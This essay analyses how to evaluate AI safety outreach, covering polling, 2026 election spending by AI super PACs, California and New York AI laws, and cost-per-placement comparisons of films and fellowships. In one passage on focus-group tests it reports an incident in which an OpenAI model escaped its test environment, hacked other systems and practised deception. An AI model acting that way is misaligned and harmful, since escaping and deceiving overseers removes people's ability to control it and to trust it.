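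The threat to jobs is another likely cause of public concern about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. At the *Newsweek* event that Mills covered, Stanford's Nathaniel Persily said that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had made the public more anxious. Those executives get far more press coverage than any safety group, and an evaluator could easily mistake their influence for the effect of a film.

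This evidence doesn't show that outreach had no effect. It mostly explains opposition to data centres, and people who dislike having one nearby can also worry about superintelligence. Buchanan heard focus group participants wonder whether data centres would expand surveillance, which is a fear about the technology rather than electricity bills. Still, some campaigners cite the data centre votes as proof that their message got through, when those votes would probably have gone the same way without their outreach.

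The effect of a real incident is harder to separate from that of outreach. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes tests of messages on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants turned dials to show their reactions. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. By August, details had come out about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Engagious replaced the warnings with this story, and participants who heard it stopped treating future dangers as scaremongering.

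These were focus groups rather than a randomized test, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. But most participants hadn't heard of the incident before they took part, so someone had to tell them about it before it could affect their views. If that holds more widely, events depend partly on outreach to change public opinion, and a film about a recent incident may persuade more people than one about a forecast.

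Engagious also found that participants supported all six of the policies it tested, including government safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Annenberg survey likewise found that many people support regulation without sharing campaigners' fears. A film about extinction may not be needed to win their agreement, in which case its value would depend on whether it makes them care more.

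### A study that could separate the causes

A study that compares a film with other possible causes of a change in public opinion has to measure how many people each cause reaches and how strongly it affects them, but national polls measure neither.

To test the film's effect, a researcher could survey a large sample of adults, then randomly assign half to watch it and half to watch something unrelated of the same length. The researcher would survey everyone again after a day, a month and six months, preferably in a questionnaire that seems unrelated to the film, so that participants don't feel pressure to agree with it. News of an incident or a local data centre would reach both groups equally, so any difference between them would come from the film.

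The study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in support for regulation, it would need about 4,400 people in each group at the final survey. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 7% in the share who put AI among their top two issues, it would need about 9,500 per group. Small increases in salience could matter a lot to a campaign, but a cheap study can't reliably detect them.

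People who are paid to watch a film may also react differently from people who click on it. The researcher can reduce this problem by asking everyone to choose from several titles before assigning the films. The reactions of people who chose the AI film are the best guide to how its real audience would react.

To compare causes, researchers could give other random groups in the same study a news report about an AI incident, about layoffs or about a data centre's effect on electricity bills. They would then multiply each report's effect on opinion by the share of the public who come across that kind of news in real life. The numbers below are invented.

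| Cause | Share of adults reached | Lasting change among them | Change in national opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films about AI risk | 4% | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| A data centre proposed nearby | 15% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| A serious AI incident in the news | 50% | 4 points | 2.0 points |

Reading a news report about a data centre is a weak substitute for living near one. To test how data centres affect opinion, the researcher could follow people in places where a company proposes one and in similar places where no company does, and compare how their views change over a year.

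One more group should get both the film and the report about the incident. If the film alone moves people by three points, the report alone by four, and the two together by twelve, then the film works mainly when events have made it believable. In that case, a campaign would do better to have a film ready and spend its promotion budget in the week after an incident than to release it on a fixed date.

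## Test whether public support changes elections and laws

Public support for AI regulation can lead to a law in several ways. Lawmakers may change their position for fear of losing their seats, or candidates may take up the issue and win. The AI industry's money may also become so unpopular that candidates turn it down, which leaves the industry's lobbyists with less to offer. Each of these depends on politicians believing that the issue will affect how people vote, or that an opponent can use it against them.

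To credit a film with part of a law, an evaluator has to show that the film changed voters' minds, and that politicians noticed the change and did something they wouldn't otherwise have done. The US elections of 3 November 2026 are the best test so far, because groups on both sides of the argument over AI spent heavily on them.

### When governments follow public opinion

Political scientists disagree about how far governments do what the public wants. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' views on a policy changed substantially. In about a third of them, the policy stayed the same. When it did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. Chance alone would have produced a match half the time, so opinion seems to matter, although politicians may sometimes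 have led the public.

Martin Gilens and Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies. The average voter's view made almost no difference once they accounted for what rich people and organized interest groups wanted. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of these questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. The rich are also divided among themselves on AI, with wealthy donors funding both sides.

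In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with public opinion in each of the 50 states. They report that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. One likely reason is that lawmakers rely on expert lobbyists when few voters are watching, and find this riskier when many are.

On this evidence, majority support for AI regulation in polls is a weak reason to expect a law. Most of these supporters vote based on other issues, so lawmakers can ignore them without losing many votes.

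Stein (2026), in *A big tech election*, argues that politicians' beliefs about why an election went the way it did may influence them more than what their own districts want. Stein cites research by Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, who compared seats that a party had barely won with seats it had barely lost. The winners' voting records depended heavily on their party and didn't seem to adapt to the district over time. This supports the idea that district opinion only weakly constrains politicians, but it doesn't test whether their beliefs about the last election influence them more.

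If Stein is right, campaigners gain by claiming that an election was about their issue, whether or not it was. Two days after the midterms, Kleinman (2026) wrote in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, that "the pro-human movement is winning". An evaluator should expect such claims from every side and examine the election results separately from them.

### What the AI groups spent

AI super PACs spent between $72 million and $79 million on the 2026 elections, according to two counts. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in filings up to 3 November. Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Gage used Transformer's tracker three days later and got $72.3 million. The later total is lower, so the two counts probably include different groups and payments.

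Spending totals for a single race can differ even more. In South Carolina, the industry spent $3.2 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham according to the filings that Gage used, and nearly $4.1 million according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) gives $4.5 million, and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives $4.8 million. Sataua's figure combines two super PACs, which may explain part of the difference.

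By the end of June, Leading the Future's network and Public First Action had together reported raising more than $220 million, about three times the total in the filings. But the filings cover only money spent for or against named candidates, while the fundraising totals also include money for salaries and general advertising about AI, as well as money still in the bank. Adding up several groups' income can also count the same dollar twice. For example, Axios reports that Leading the Future passed $20 million to two of its affiliates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the network had just over $20 million left after the election.

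The filings also show that the industry's side spent less on candidates than groups that want more regulation, $27.9 million compared with $44.4 million, according to Gage. In late June, the same tracker's totals were $22 million for the industry's side and nearly $28 million for its opponents, according to Fortune (2026). Between then and November, the industry's side therefore spent about $6 million and its opponents about $16 million.

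Both sides spent most heavily on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, roughly a third of the pro-regulation groups' total spending on candidates, but he lost.

### How the candidates fared

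Both networks have high win rates. After Bores's defeat, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had also won.

A group can achieve a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its side won all 74 races in which it was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI and crypto groups together spent money on 171 contests, 105 of which White considers safe bets.

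The competitive races are more informative, so the table leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats. It covers the other general-election candidates Gage names for the two main networks.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First (pro-regulation) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 candidates, compared with only 8 for predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose.

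In Florida's 25th district, the pro-regulation network Public First spent $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future spent $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by five points.

Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican backed by Public First who won. Crypto groups spent $13.5 million against his opponent, about fifty times as much as Public First spent on Ricketts.

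Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates who lost. One of them, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, but his was only one race.

### Separating AI from the Democratic wave

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They flipped at least seven Senate seats (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and more than 40 House seats (Gage). One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932. With a swing that large, most Republicans in close races were likely to lose regardless of their views on AI.

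Other rich donors also did badly, so the AI industry's losses don't show that voters singled it out. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races for office.

Newsweek tried to isolate the effect of AI by rating every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day (87%) were boosters. We can't tell from this whether being a booster hurt their chances, because Newsweek doesn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the results.

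The advertising makes the results even harder to interpret, because many of the AI groups' ads didn't mention AI and attacked opponents over issues like health care and the cost of living. A candidate who wins this way owes something to the donors, but the win is little evidence of what voters think about AI safety.

Some people with a stake in the cause have been cautious about claiming credit for the election results. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. In the Transformer article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the national result.

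A better test would compare each candidate's margin with the margin predicted from the district's past voting and the national swing. Suppose a Republican won a district by ten points last time and the national swing is eight points toward Democrats. The Republican should now win by two. If a Democrat who campaigned on AI wins by one instead, that Democrat has beaten the prediction by three points.

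Such predictions are often far off for individual races, so the evaluator needs many races. If the typical miss is six points, the average over four races could easily be off by three. Democrats aired ads against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). An average over 130 races would typically be off by only about half a point. But candidates probably ran these ads where they expected them to work, so even a clear difference might partly reflect the choice of races.

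### When industry money hurts a candidate

The South Carolina race is the best example of industry money becoming a liability. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and said she cared more about data centres than living costs. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Graham might have lost anyway, since Democrats won several other states that Republicans had expected to hold, but Andrews evidently thought the industry's support was worth attacking.

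Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act. Calvin argues that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made Bores better known, but so did the $15 million spent on his side.

His defeat also hurt the pro-regulation side less than it seemed to. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. An evaluator who recorded the primary as a victory for the industry would miss that both leading candidates wanted to regulate it.

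Evidence from Republican primaries in Utah is mixed. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign and won his state Senate primary. On the same day, Congressman Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked his position on a huge proposed data centre. Moore hadn't opposed the project but had called for local people to have a say over water and other resources.

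Leading the Future seems to have become more careful. It had $34 million available in late October but had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future may also have been saving money for 2028. Nearly all its candidates had won their primaries, so its support can't have hurt many of them much.

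The industry's restraint could matter more to an evaluator than any single result. If lawmakers no longer fear a company's threat to spend $5 million against them, they can vote for regulation even if most of their voters don't care about it. But a film about extinction deserves little of the credit for this. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent. Those ads were mostly about household bills and corruption.

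### The votes against data centres

Voters had a more direct say in local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of the 41 went against the industry. The measures were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on companies that want tax breaks.

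These 41 places aren't a random sample of American towns. A measure usually reaches the ballot because opponents have organized, often against a particular project. Still, the result fits a May Gallup survey, cited by Newsweek, in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

It is much less clear whether these voters would also support AI safety rules. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". Voters had seen builders get tax breaks while their electricity bills went up and they had trouble getting water. Politicians can address these complaints without requiring AI safety tests.

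Shortly before the election, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped companies from passing the cost of grid upgrades for data centres on to households and small businesses. The bill failed, and Husted lost the election. His sponsorship is what we should expect if lawmakers fear losing votes. But he was responding to anger about electricity prices, and the bill would have done nothing for someone worried about losing control of AI.

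The two causes can still help each other. A moratorium on data centres limits the supply of computing power, whatever its supporters' motives. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. People who want AI development to slow down may welcome that, although companies could build elsewhere, and having fewer chips wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

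The local campaigns also produce organizers who have learned how to win a vote. A safety group could ask them to support mandatory testing of powerful models and count how many agree. A better test would be to poll voters in places that restricted data centres, showing half of them a proposal for safety tests and the other half a proposal to make data centres pay for their own power. If far more people would switch their vote over the second proposal, the coalition is mainly concerned with local costs, and lawmakers would have little reason to fear it when they vote on safety.

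### How California and New York passed their laws

State laws give a different kind of evidence, because an evaluator can trace when a bill changed and who asked for the changes. California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue them if they didn't. Majorities favoured the bill in polls commissioned by its supporters, and more than a hundred actors and other people in entertainment signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

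Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written the first bill, drew on their recommendations to write a narrower one, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the first bill, endorsed SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

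The public had apparently supported regulation before the veto, so public support alone can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The bills differed more in their text and in how strongly companies opposed them, and changing both took staff work and negotiation.

Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, describes Calvin, its general counsel, as a central figure behind the law. This is Encode's own account, but it is plausible given his degrees in law and public policy and his earlier work for the Senate Judiciary Committee. A count of research hires would miss his contribution. Encode began as a youth campaign, so in this case public organizing helped create an employer for policy staff.

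New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, even though national polls at the time showed majority support for stricter regulation.

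Public pressure may have had effects that are hard to see. Newsom might not have sought a replacement for SB 1047 if the veto had gone unnoticed, and lawmakers may have known that supporting safety rules would be popular. An evaluator could interview the aides who handled each bill and ask what changed their employer's mind, without suggesting an answer. The evaluator could then check their answers against dated records of letters and calls. If lawmakers committed before the calls came in, campaigners deserve little credit for those votes.

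The election results of the legislators who wrote the laws provide some evidence that voters don't punish politicians for regulating AI. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support. Bores lost, but to another supporter of the RAISE Act. Both ran in heavily Democratic cities, so neither result shows how a legislator who wrote such a law would do in a swing district.

### What Congress may do next

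The bill closest to what many campaigners want is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. According to Reason, Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

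Hashim expects Congress to pass a less drastic but still strong law in early 2027 that requires testing and government approval for the most powerful models. It would be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim argues that Democrats have called AI a top priority, that their large majorities let them compromise less, and that lawmakers are now less afraid of industry money.

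This forecast from the morning after the election depends on several other people. If Democrats have 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, and he has strongly supported the AI industry.

Even if Hashim is right, an evaluator would have trouble working out how much outreach contributed to the law. Democrats won their majorities largely because of other issues, so the main cause of the law could be voters concerned about grocery prices. New AI models are another cause. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that AI safety and cybersecurity rapidly became more visible in Washington after the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Outreach might have helped make AI a priority for the new majority, or keep mandatory testing in the bill when lobbyists wanted it out. Election results wouldn't show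 either effect, though both could be very valuable.

### Whether a mass movement splits the parties

Critics of mass campaigning worry that it will turn AI safety into one party's cause and provoke powerful opponents. A member of Congress who supports a bill that the other side's activists have adopted may face a primary challenge for helping them. Karnofsky gave a related warning in 2016, although he was mostly worried about alienating AI researchers.

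Voters hadn't split along party lines on AI regulation by 2026. In the Annenberg survey, most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Newsweek found that the average views of Republican and Democratic lawmakers were close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

Data centres were the exception. On the same five-point scale, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Data centres have also drawn the largest popular movement of any AI issue, so the split fits the critics' prediction. But Trump took his firmest position on AI here too, telling communities in August that they should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". That gave Republican lawmakers a reason to support data centres whether or not anyone was protesting, so the movement may not have caused the split.

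The election may widen the partisan divide on AI regulation. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost, so the new Congress will have fewer Republicans who owe anything to a pro-regulation group. Democrats who won after attacking the industry have a strong incentive to attack it again. Hashim expects the opposite, because Republicans who blame Trump for their losses may feel freer to vote against him. Either could happen. A law needs only four Republican votes in the Senate, so a small change in Republican support would decide whether it passes.

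The claim that public campaigns provoke opponents is weaker. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and only a month after the first AI in Context film came out. It chose Bores as its main target because he had written a law. The industry would probably have organized against serious regulation even if its supporters had worked quietly, and lawmakers like Bores would have been easier to intimidate without public support.

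Both parties also resisted the industry together in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. State officials, including 17 Republican governors, had objected to the moratorium. Many of these officials were defending their states' powers or worried about children online, so the vote doesn't measure concern about extinction. But AI was already prominent in the news, and publicity hadn't yet made the parties take opposite sides.

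An evaluator can test the objection by repeating Newsweek's ratings over the next two years. Mass campaigns about superintelligence are growing, and more Democrats are likely to adopt the issue. If Republican lawmakers' ratings on safety move towards their ratings on data centres while their opinions on other AI issues stay about the same, the critics' case will be much stronger.

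## Compare a broad programme with a targeted one

A film about AI risk may lead to a few hires, some donations, a thousand letters and a slightly better chance that a law passes, while a fellowship produces mostly hires. To compare them, an evaluator has to express every result in the same unit and divide each programme's total by its cost.

### The formula

value per dollar = (sum, over each kind of result, of number × counterfactual share × value of one, − harms) ÷ cost

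- The number is how many results of one kind followed contact with the programme.
- The counterfactual share is the fraction of them that would not have happened without the programme.
- The value of one is what a single result is worth in a common unit. A convenient unit is one research hire.
- Harms are the damage the programme is likely to do, in the same unit.
- The cost is everything that went into the programme, including unpaid work and publicity from other organizations.

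Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that a hire adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The counterfactual share accounts for the first condition, and the value assigned to each hire should reflect the second.

The value of a programme also depends on how soon its participants start work. In the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because people who enter a young field early can do more to influence its direction. At that rate, if a student watches a film today and starts work in four years, their first year of work is worth 41% as much as a year of work now. Someone who thinks the best research will need more advanced AI models would discount later work less, or even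 prefer it.

Harms are easy to leave out of the comparison because nobody reports them. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* mentions misrepresenting ideas to a broad audience, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. Targeted programmes also have unreported harms. If 2,000 people each spend three hours applying to a fellowship with 20 places, the applications take about three years of full-time work in total.

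To compare donations with hires, the evaluator needs an exchange rate between them. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives a rough one. Respondents compared several kinds of result with $1 million given to a sensible grantmaker, and the median answer implied that a researcher is worth $125,000. At that rate, $50,000 in small gifts equals 0.4 of a researcher. But the answers varied widely, and the survey's author recommends using them only as a very rough starting point.

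### When a count of research hires misleads

Suppose two programmes cost the same and do no harm, and the evaluator has already removed the hires that would have happened anyway. If *w* is the value of a non-research hire compared with a research hire, each programme is worth:

research hires + *w* × non-research hires

Counting only research hires sets *w* to zero. This understates every programme's value, but it still ranks programmes correctly if non-research hires are proportional to research hires. A programme with 10 researchers and 20 other staff is worth five times as much as one with 2 researchers and 4 other staff, for any *w*.

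A count of researchers can put programmes in the wrong order only if the programmes produce different mixes of researchers and other staff. In a made-up example, a broad programme produces 2 researchers and 6 other staff, while a targeted one produces 10 researchers and 2 other staff.

| Value of a non-research hire (*w*) | Broad: 2 + 6*w* | Targeted: 10 + 2*w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
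| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 |

The targeted programme has 8 more researchers and the broad one has 4 more of the other staff, so the order reverses only if *w*, the value of one of the other staff relative to a researcher, is more than 8 ÷ 4, or 2. A different mix of staff does not by itself make the count misleading.

Clay's argument that research is not the most neglected talent is a reason to set *w* above 1. Setting it above 2 is harder to defend, because *w* is an average that includes junior policy assistants and event staff. One exceptional person could still raise it that high. If the broad programme's six people are a founder worth 10 researchers and five others worth half a researcher each, *w* is about 2.1. The comparison then depends on whether the programme can be expected to find another founder.

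Researchers also vary enormously in impact. A commenter on the grantmaking survey thought that people who all fitted its description of an exceptional technical researcher might differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, neither programme's headcount is a good guide to its value.

The Center for AI Safety's model, for example, counts only research. Its unit is a year of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. Its designers acknowledge that this gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, and suggest setting an exchange rate between research years and other results.

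*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* ranks the Atlas Fellowship, which mainly taught clear thinking, last. The fellowship cost $9 million and produced an estimated 43 research years, or 4.7 per million dollars, compared with 19 for an undergraduate course in machine learning safety and 340 for undergraduate research stipends. These estimates leave out the benefits of Atlas's broader aims, which would have to be worth about three times its research benefits for Atlas to match the course and about 70 times to match the stipends. Including them could plausibly have changed Atlas's position relative to the course, but it's hard to imagine them closing the gap with the stipends.

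Some funders already use a broader count. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $13 million to 28 organizations that help people move into useful careers in several fields, including global health. It judged the career-advising and fellowship programmes among them by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for their budget. This count includes moves into non-research jobs, but counting every change equally would set *w* to 1.

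### How many people a film has to place

Dividing a film's cost by a fellowship's cost per placed person gives the number of people the film would need to place to match the fellowship's cost-effectiveness. An evaluator can do this without knowing how many people the film actually placed. 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 film cost $160,000 and had 8.9 million views. If a fellowship costs $40,000 per placed person, the film would need to place 4 people, or one for every 2.2 million views.

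That $40,000 is close to what MATS seems to cost. In late 2024 Kidd said that MATS could take extra fellows for $35,000 each. If 80% of them go on to work in AI safety or security, the share MATS now reports for its alumni, each placement costs about $44,000. But an earlier MATS survey of 72 alumni found only 49% in formal alignment jobs, with another 29% doing independent research. Counting only formal jobs raises the cost to $71,000. The true cost may be higher still, because fewer than half of the alumni answered, and those who had found jobs may have been more likely to reply. The $35,000 also leaves out the time of mentors, whom MATS doesn't pay and who Kidd says are much scarcer than strong fellows.

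AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, is cheaper. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research looked up 101 attendees of three online camps. They found that 21 had first published work on AI after attending, and judged that 8 of these had plausibly changed career because of the camp. They therefore assumed that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. The camp costs $60,000 to $300,000 per hundred participants, or $6,000 to $60,000 per additional researcher.

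The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp themselves. The participant survey also allows a less favorable estimate. Only 4 people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Counting everyone who didn't reply as a no, that is 4 out of 249 participants, which puts the cost per researcher between $37,500 and $187,500.

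| Basis for the fellowship or camp | Cost per placed person | People the film must place | Views per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, lowest estimate | $6,000 | 27 | 330,000 |
| AI Safety Camp, middle estimates | $12,000–30,000 | 5–13 | 670,000–1.7 million |
| MATS, 80% placed | $44,000 | 3.7 | 2.4 million |
| AI Safety Camp, highest estimate | $60,000 | 2.7 | 3.3 million |
| MATS, 49% placed | $71,000 | 2.2 | 4.0 million |
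| MATS, 49% placed, half of them anyway | $143,000 | 1.1 | 7.9 million |

The camp's figures already exclude people who would have become researchers anyway. The MATS figures include them, except in the last row, which uses an invented share of one half. Nobody knows the true share, but 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would often have found another way into the field.

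Policy fellowships may cost about as much. Talos Network budgeted €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 people a year, which is €50,000 each. If 70% of them go into AI policy and safety, the same share as its earlier alumni, each placement costs about €72,000. The main fellowship probably costs less per placement, because the budget also covers a new programme for senior people.

At one career per million views, the AI 2027 film would cost less per career than every MATS figure in the table, but more than the lower estimates for AI Safety Camp. However, a funder has to decide before knowing how many people will watch. With 50,000 views, the most that 80,000 Hours expected, one viewer in 14,000 would have needed to start a career through the film for it to match MATS at $44,000 per career.

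The evidence on fellowships is weaker than their placement rates suggest. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes and found that only one published its full cost per outcome, only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had a comparison group. Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. That is a reasonable aim, but it means each placement should be credited with the months saved rather than a whole career. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, responded to the audit by publishing its full cost per outcome, and plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

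### Add the chance of a law separately

In the formula, the value of public support is the rise in the chance that a law passes, multiplied by the law's value. A film that raises the chance from 20% to 20.01% adds one in 10,000. If the law is worth 100,000 research hires, the support the film adds is worth 10 hires. The table shows how the result changes with different guesses.

| Rise in the chance of a law | Law worth 1,000 researchers | Law worth 100,000 researchers |
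|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

The same film could be worth as little as a thousandth of a researcher or as much as a hundred researchers, and the evidence on how public support affects laws is far too weak to choose between these figures. Either programme can therefore look better, depending on the values chosen for the two inputs. The film's effect could also be negative if it provokes a backlash or helps to pass a bad law.

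It is better to compare the hires first and then work out how large an effect on the law would change the answer. In the invented example above, with *w* at 1, the targeted programme leads by 12 to 8. The broad programme overtakes it if its extra effect on the chance of a law is worth more than four researchers. For a law worth 100,000 researchers, that extra effect has to be more than 0.004 percentage points. For a law worth 1,000, it has to be more than 0.4 points. A funder can then decide which seems believable.

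GiveWell reports some results at two levels. For one programme that pays families to vaccinate infants, it estimates a cost of $146 per additional infant vaccinated and $4,500 per life saved. A reader who doubts the link between vaccinations and lives saved can still use the first figure. A film-maker could likewise report the cost per person placed in a job separately from the effect on laws.

Leaving public support out of the comparison would be a mistake, because that treats it as having no value. Doing so favours targeted programmes, just as an optimistic guess about its value favours films.

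### Count each person once

Several programmes can claim credit for the same career. Kidd read Yudkowsky's fiction at school and helped run a university group. Reading Toby Ord's *The Precipice* convinced Kidd that AI was the most pressing risk. Kidd then took an introductory course, joined the MATS pilot and attended a workshop in Berkeley before helping to run MATS. If the group, the book, the course, the workshop and MATS were each credited with one career, a funder who added up the credits would count Kidd five times.

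Funders could avoid this by asking programmes to use a shared, anonymous code for each person. Kairos is building a database of consenting participants and job applicants, which might make this possible. Without a shared code, funders can at least ask each programme which other programmes its alumni took part in.

An evaluator can also count the same result twice. If a viewer donates $100,000 and an advocacy group uses it to hire a policy adviser, the evaluator should count the gift or the adviser's work, but not both. Part of an adviser's value is the chance of getting a good law passed, so an evaluator who counts that chance separately should leave it out of the value of a policy hire. That evaluator should also leave out lawmakers' signatures on a campaign statement if their main use is to help pass the law.

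### When a film feeds a course

Many people need both kinds of programme, although the comparison so far assumes that each works alone. In *Experience report*, a project manager living in Germany describes first learning of AI governance as a career from a book by 80,000 Hours, then finding an ML4Good course on the organisation's job board. The book offered no training, but the manager might never have looked for the course without it.

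Many researchers attend both AI Safety Camp and MATS, one after the other. Holton argues that the programmes complement each other, so a lower cost per researcher at one doesn't mean that a funder should close the other. The Center for AI Safety's model doesn't include interactions of this kind.

Suppose a country gets this many new AI safety staff in a year, depending on whether a film comes out and a course runs. (The numbers are invented.)

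| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| No film | 10 | 15 |
| Film | 12 | 25 |

The film alone adds 2 people and the course alone adds 5, but together they add 15. The film therefore adds 10 people if the course is already running, and the course adds 13 if the film is already out. The makers of the film and the course can't claim 10 and 13 respectively, because that would count 23 people when only 15 were added.

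If the course will run anyway, a funder should credit the film with 10. A funder deciding whether to pay for both should divide the 15 by their combined cost. To share the credit in a report, the evaluator can average what each one adds with and without the other, which gives the film 6 and the course 9, for a total of 15. This average, which economists call the Shapley value, divides credit fairly but is a poor guide to what to fund next, because it includes situations the funder doesn't face.

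The film's 10 also depends on the course having room. If the course has to expand, the evaluator should add the cost of the extra places to the film's cost. Employers told 80,000 Hours that experienced people may need only one course, and the combination of film and course looks most promising for them.

### What to record from the start

A programme's staff can't reconstruct most of this information years later. They should record:

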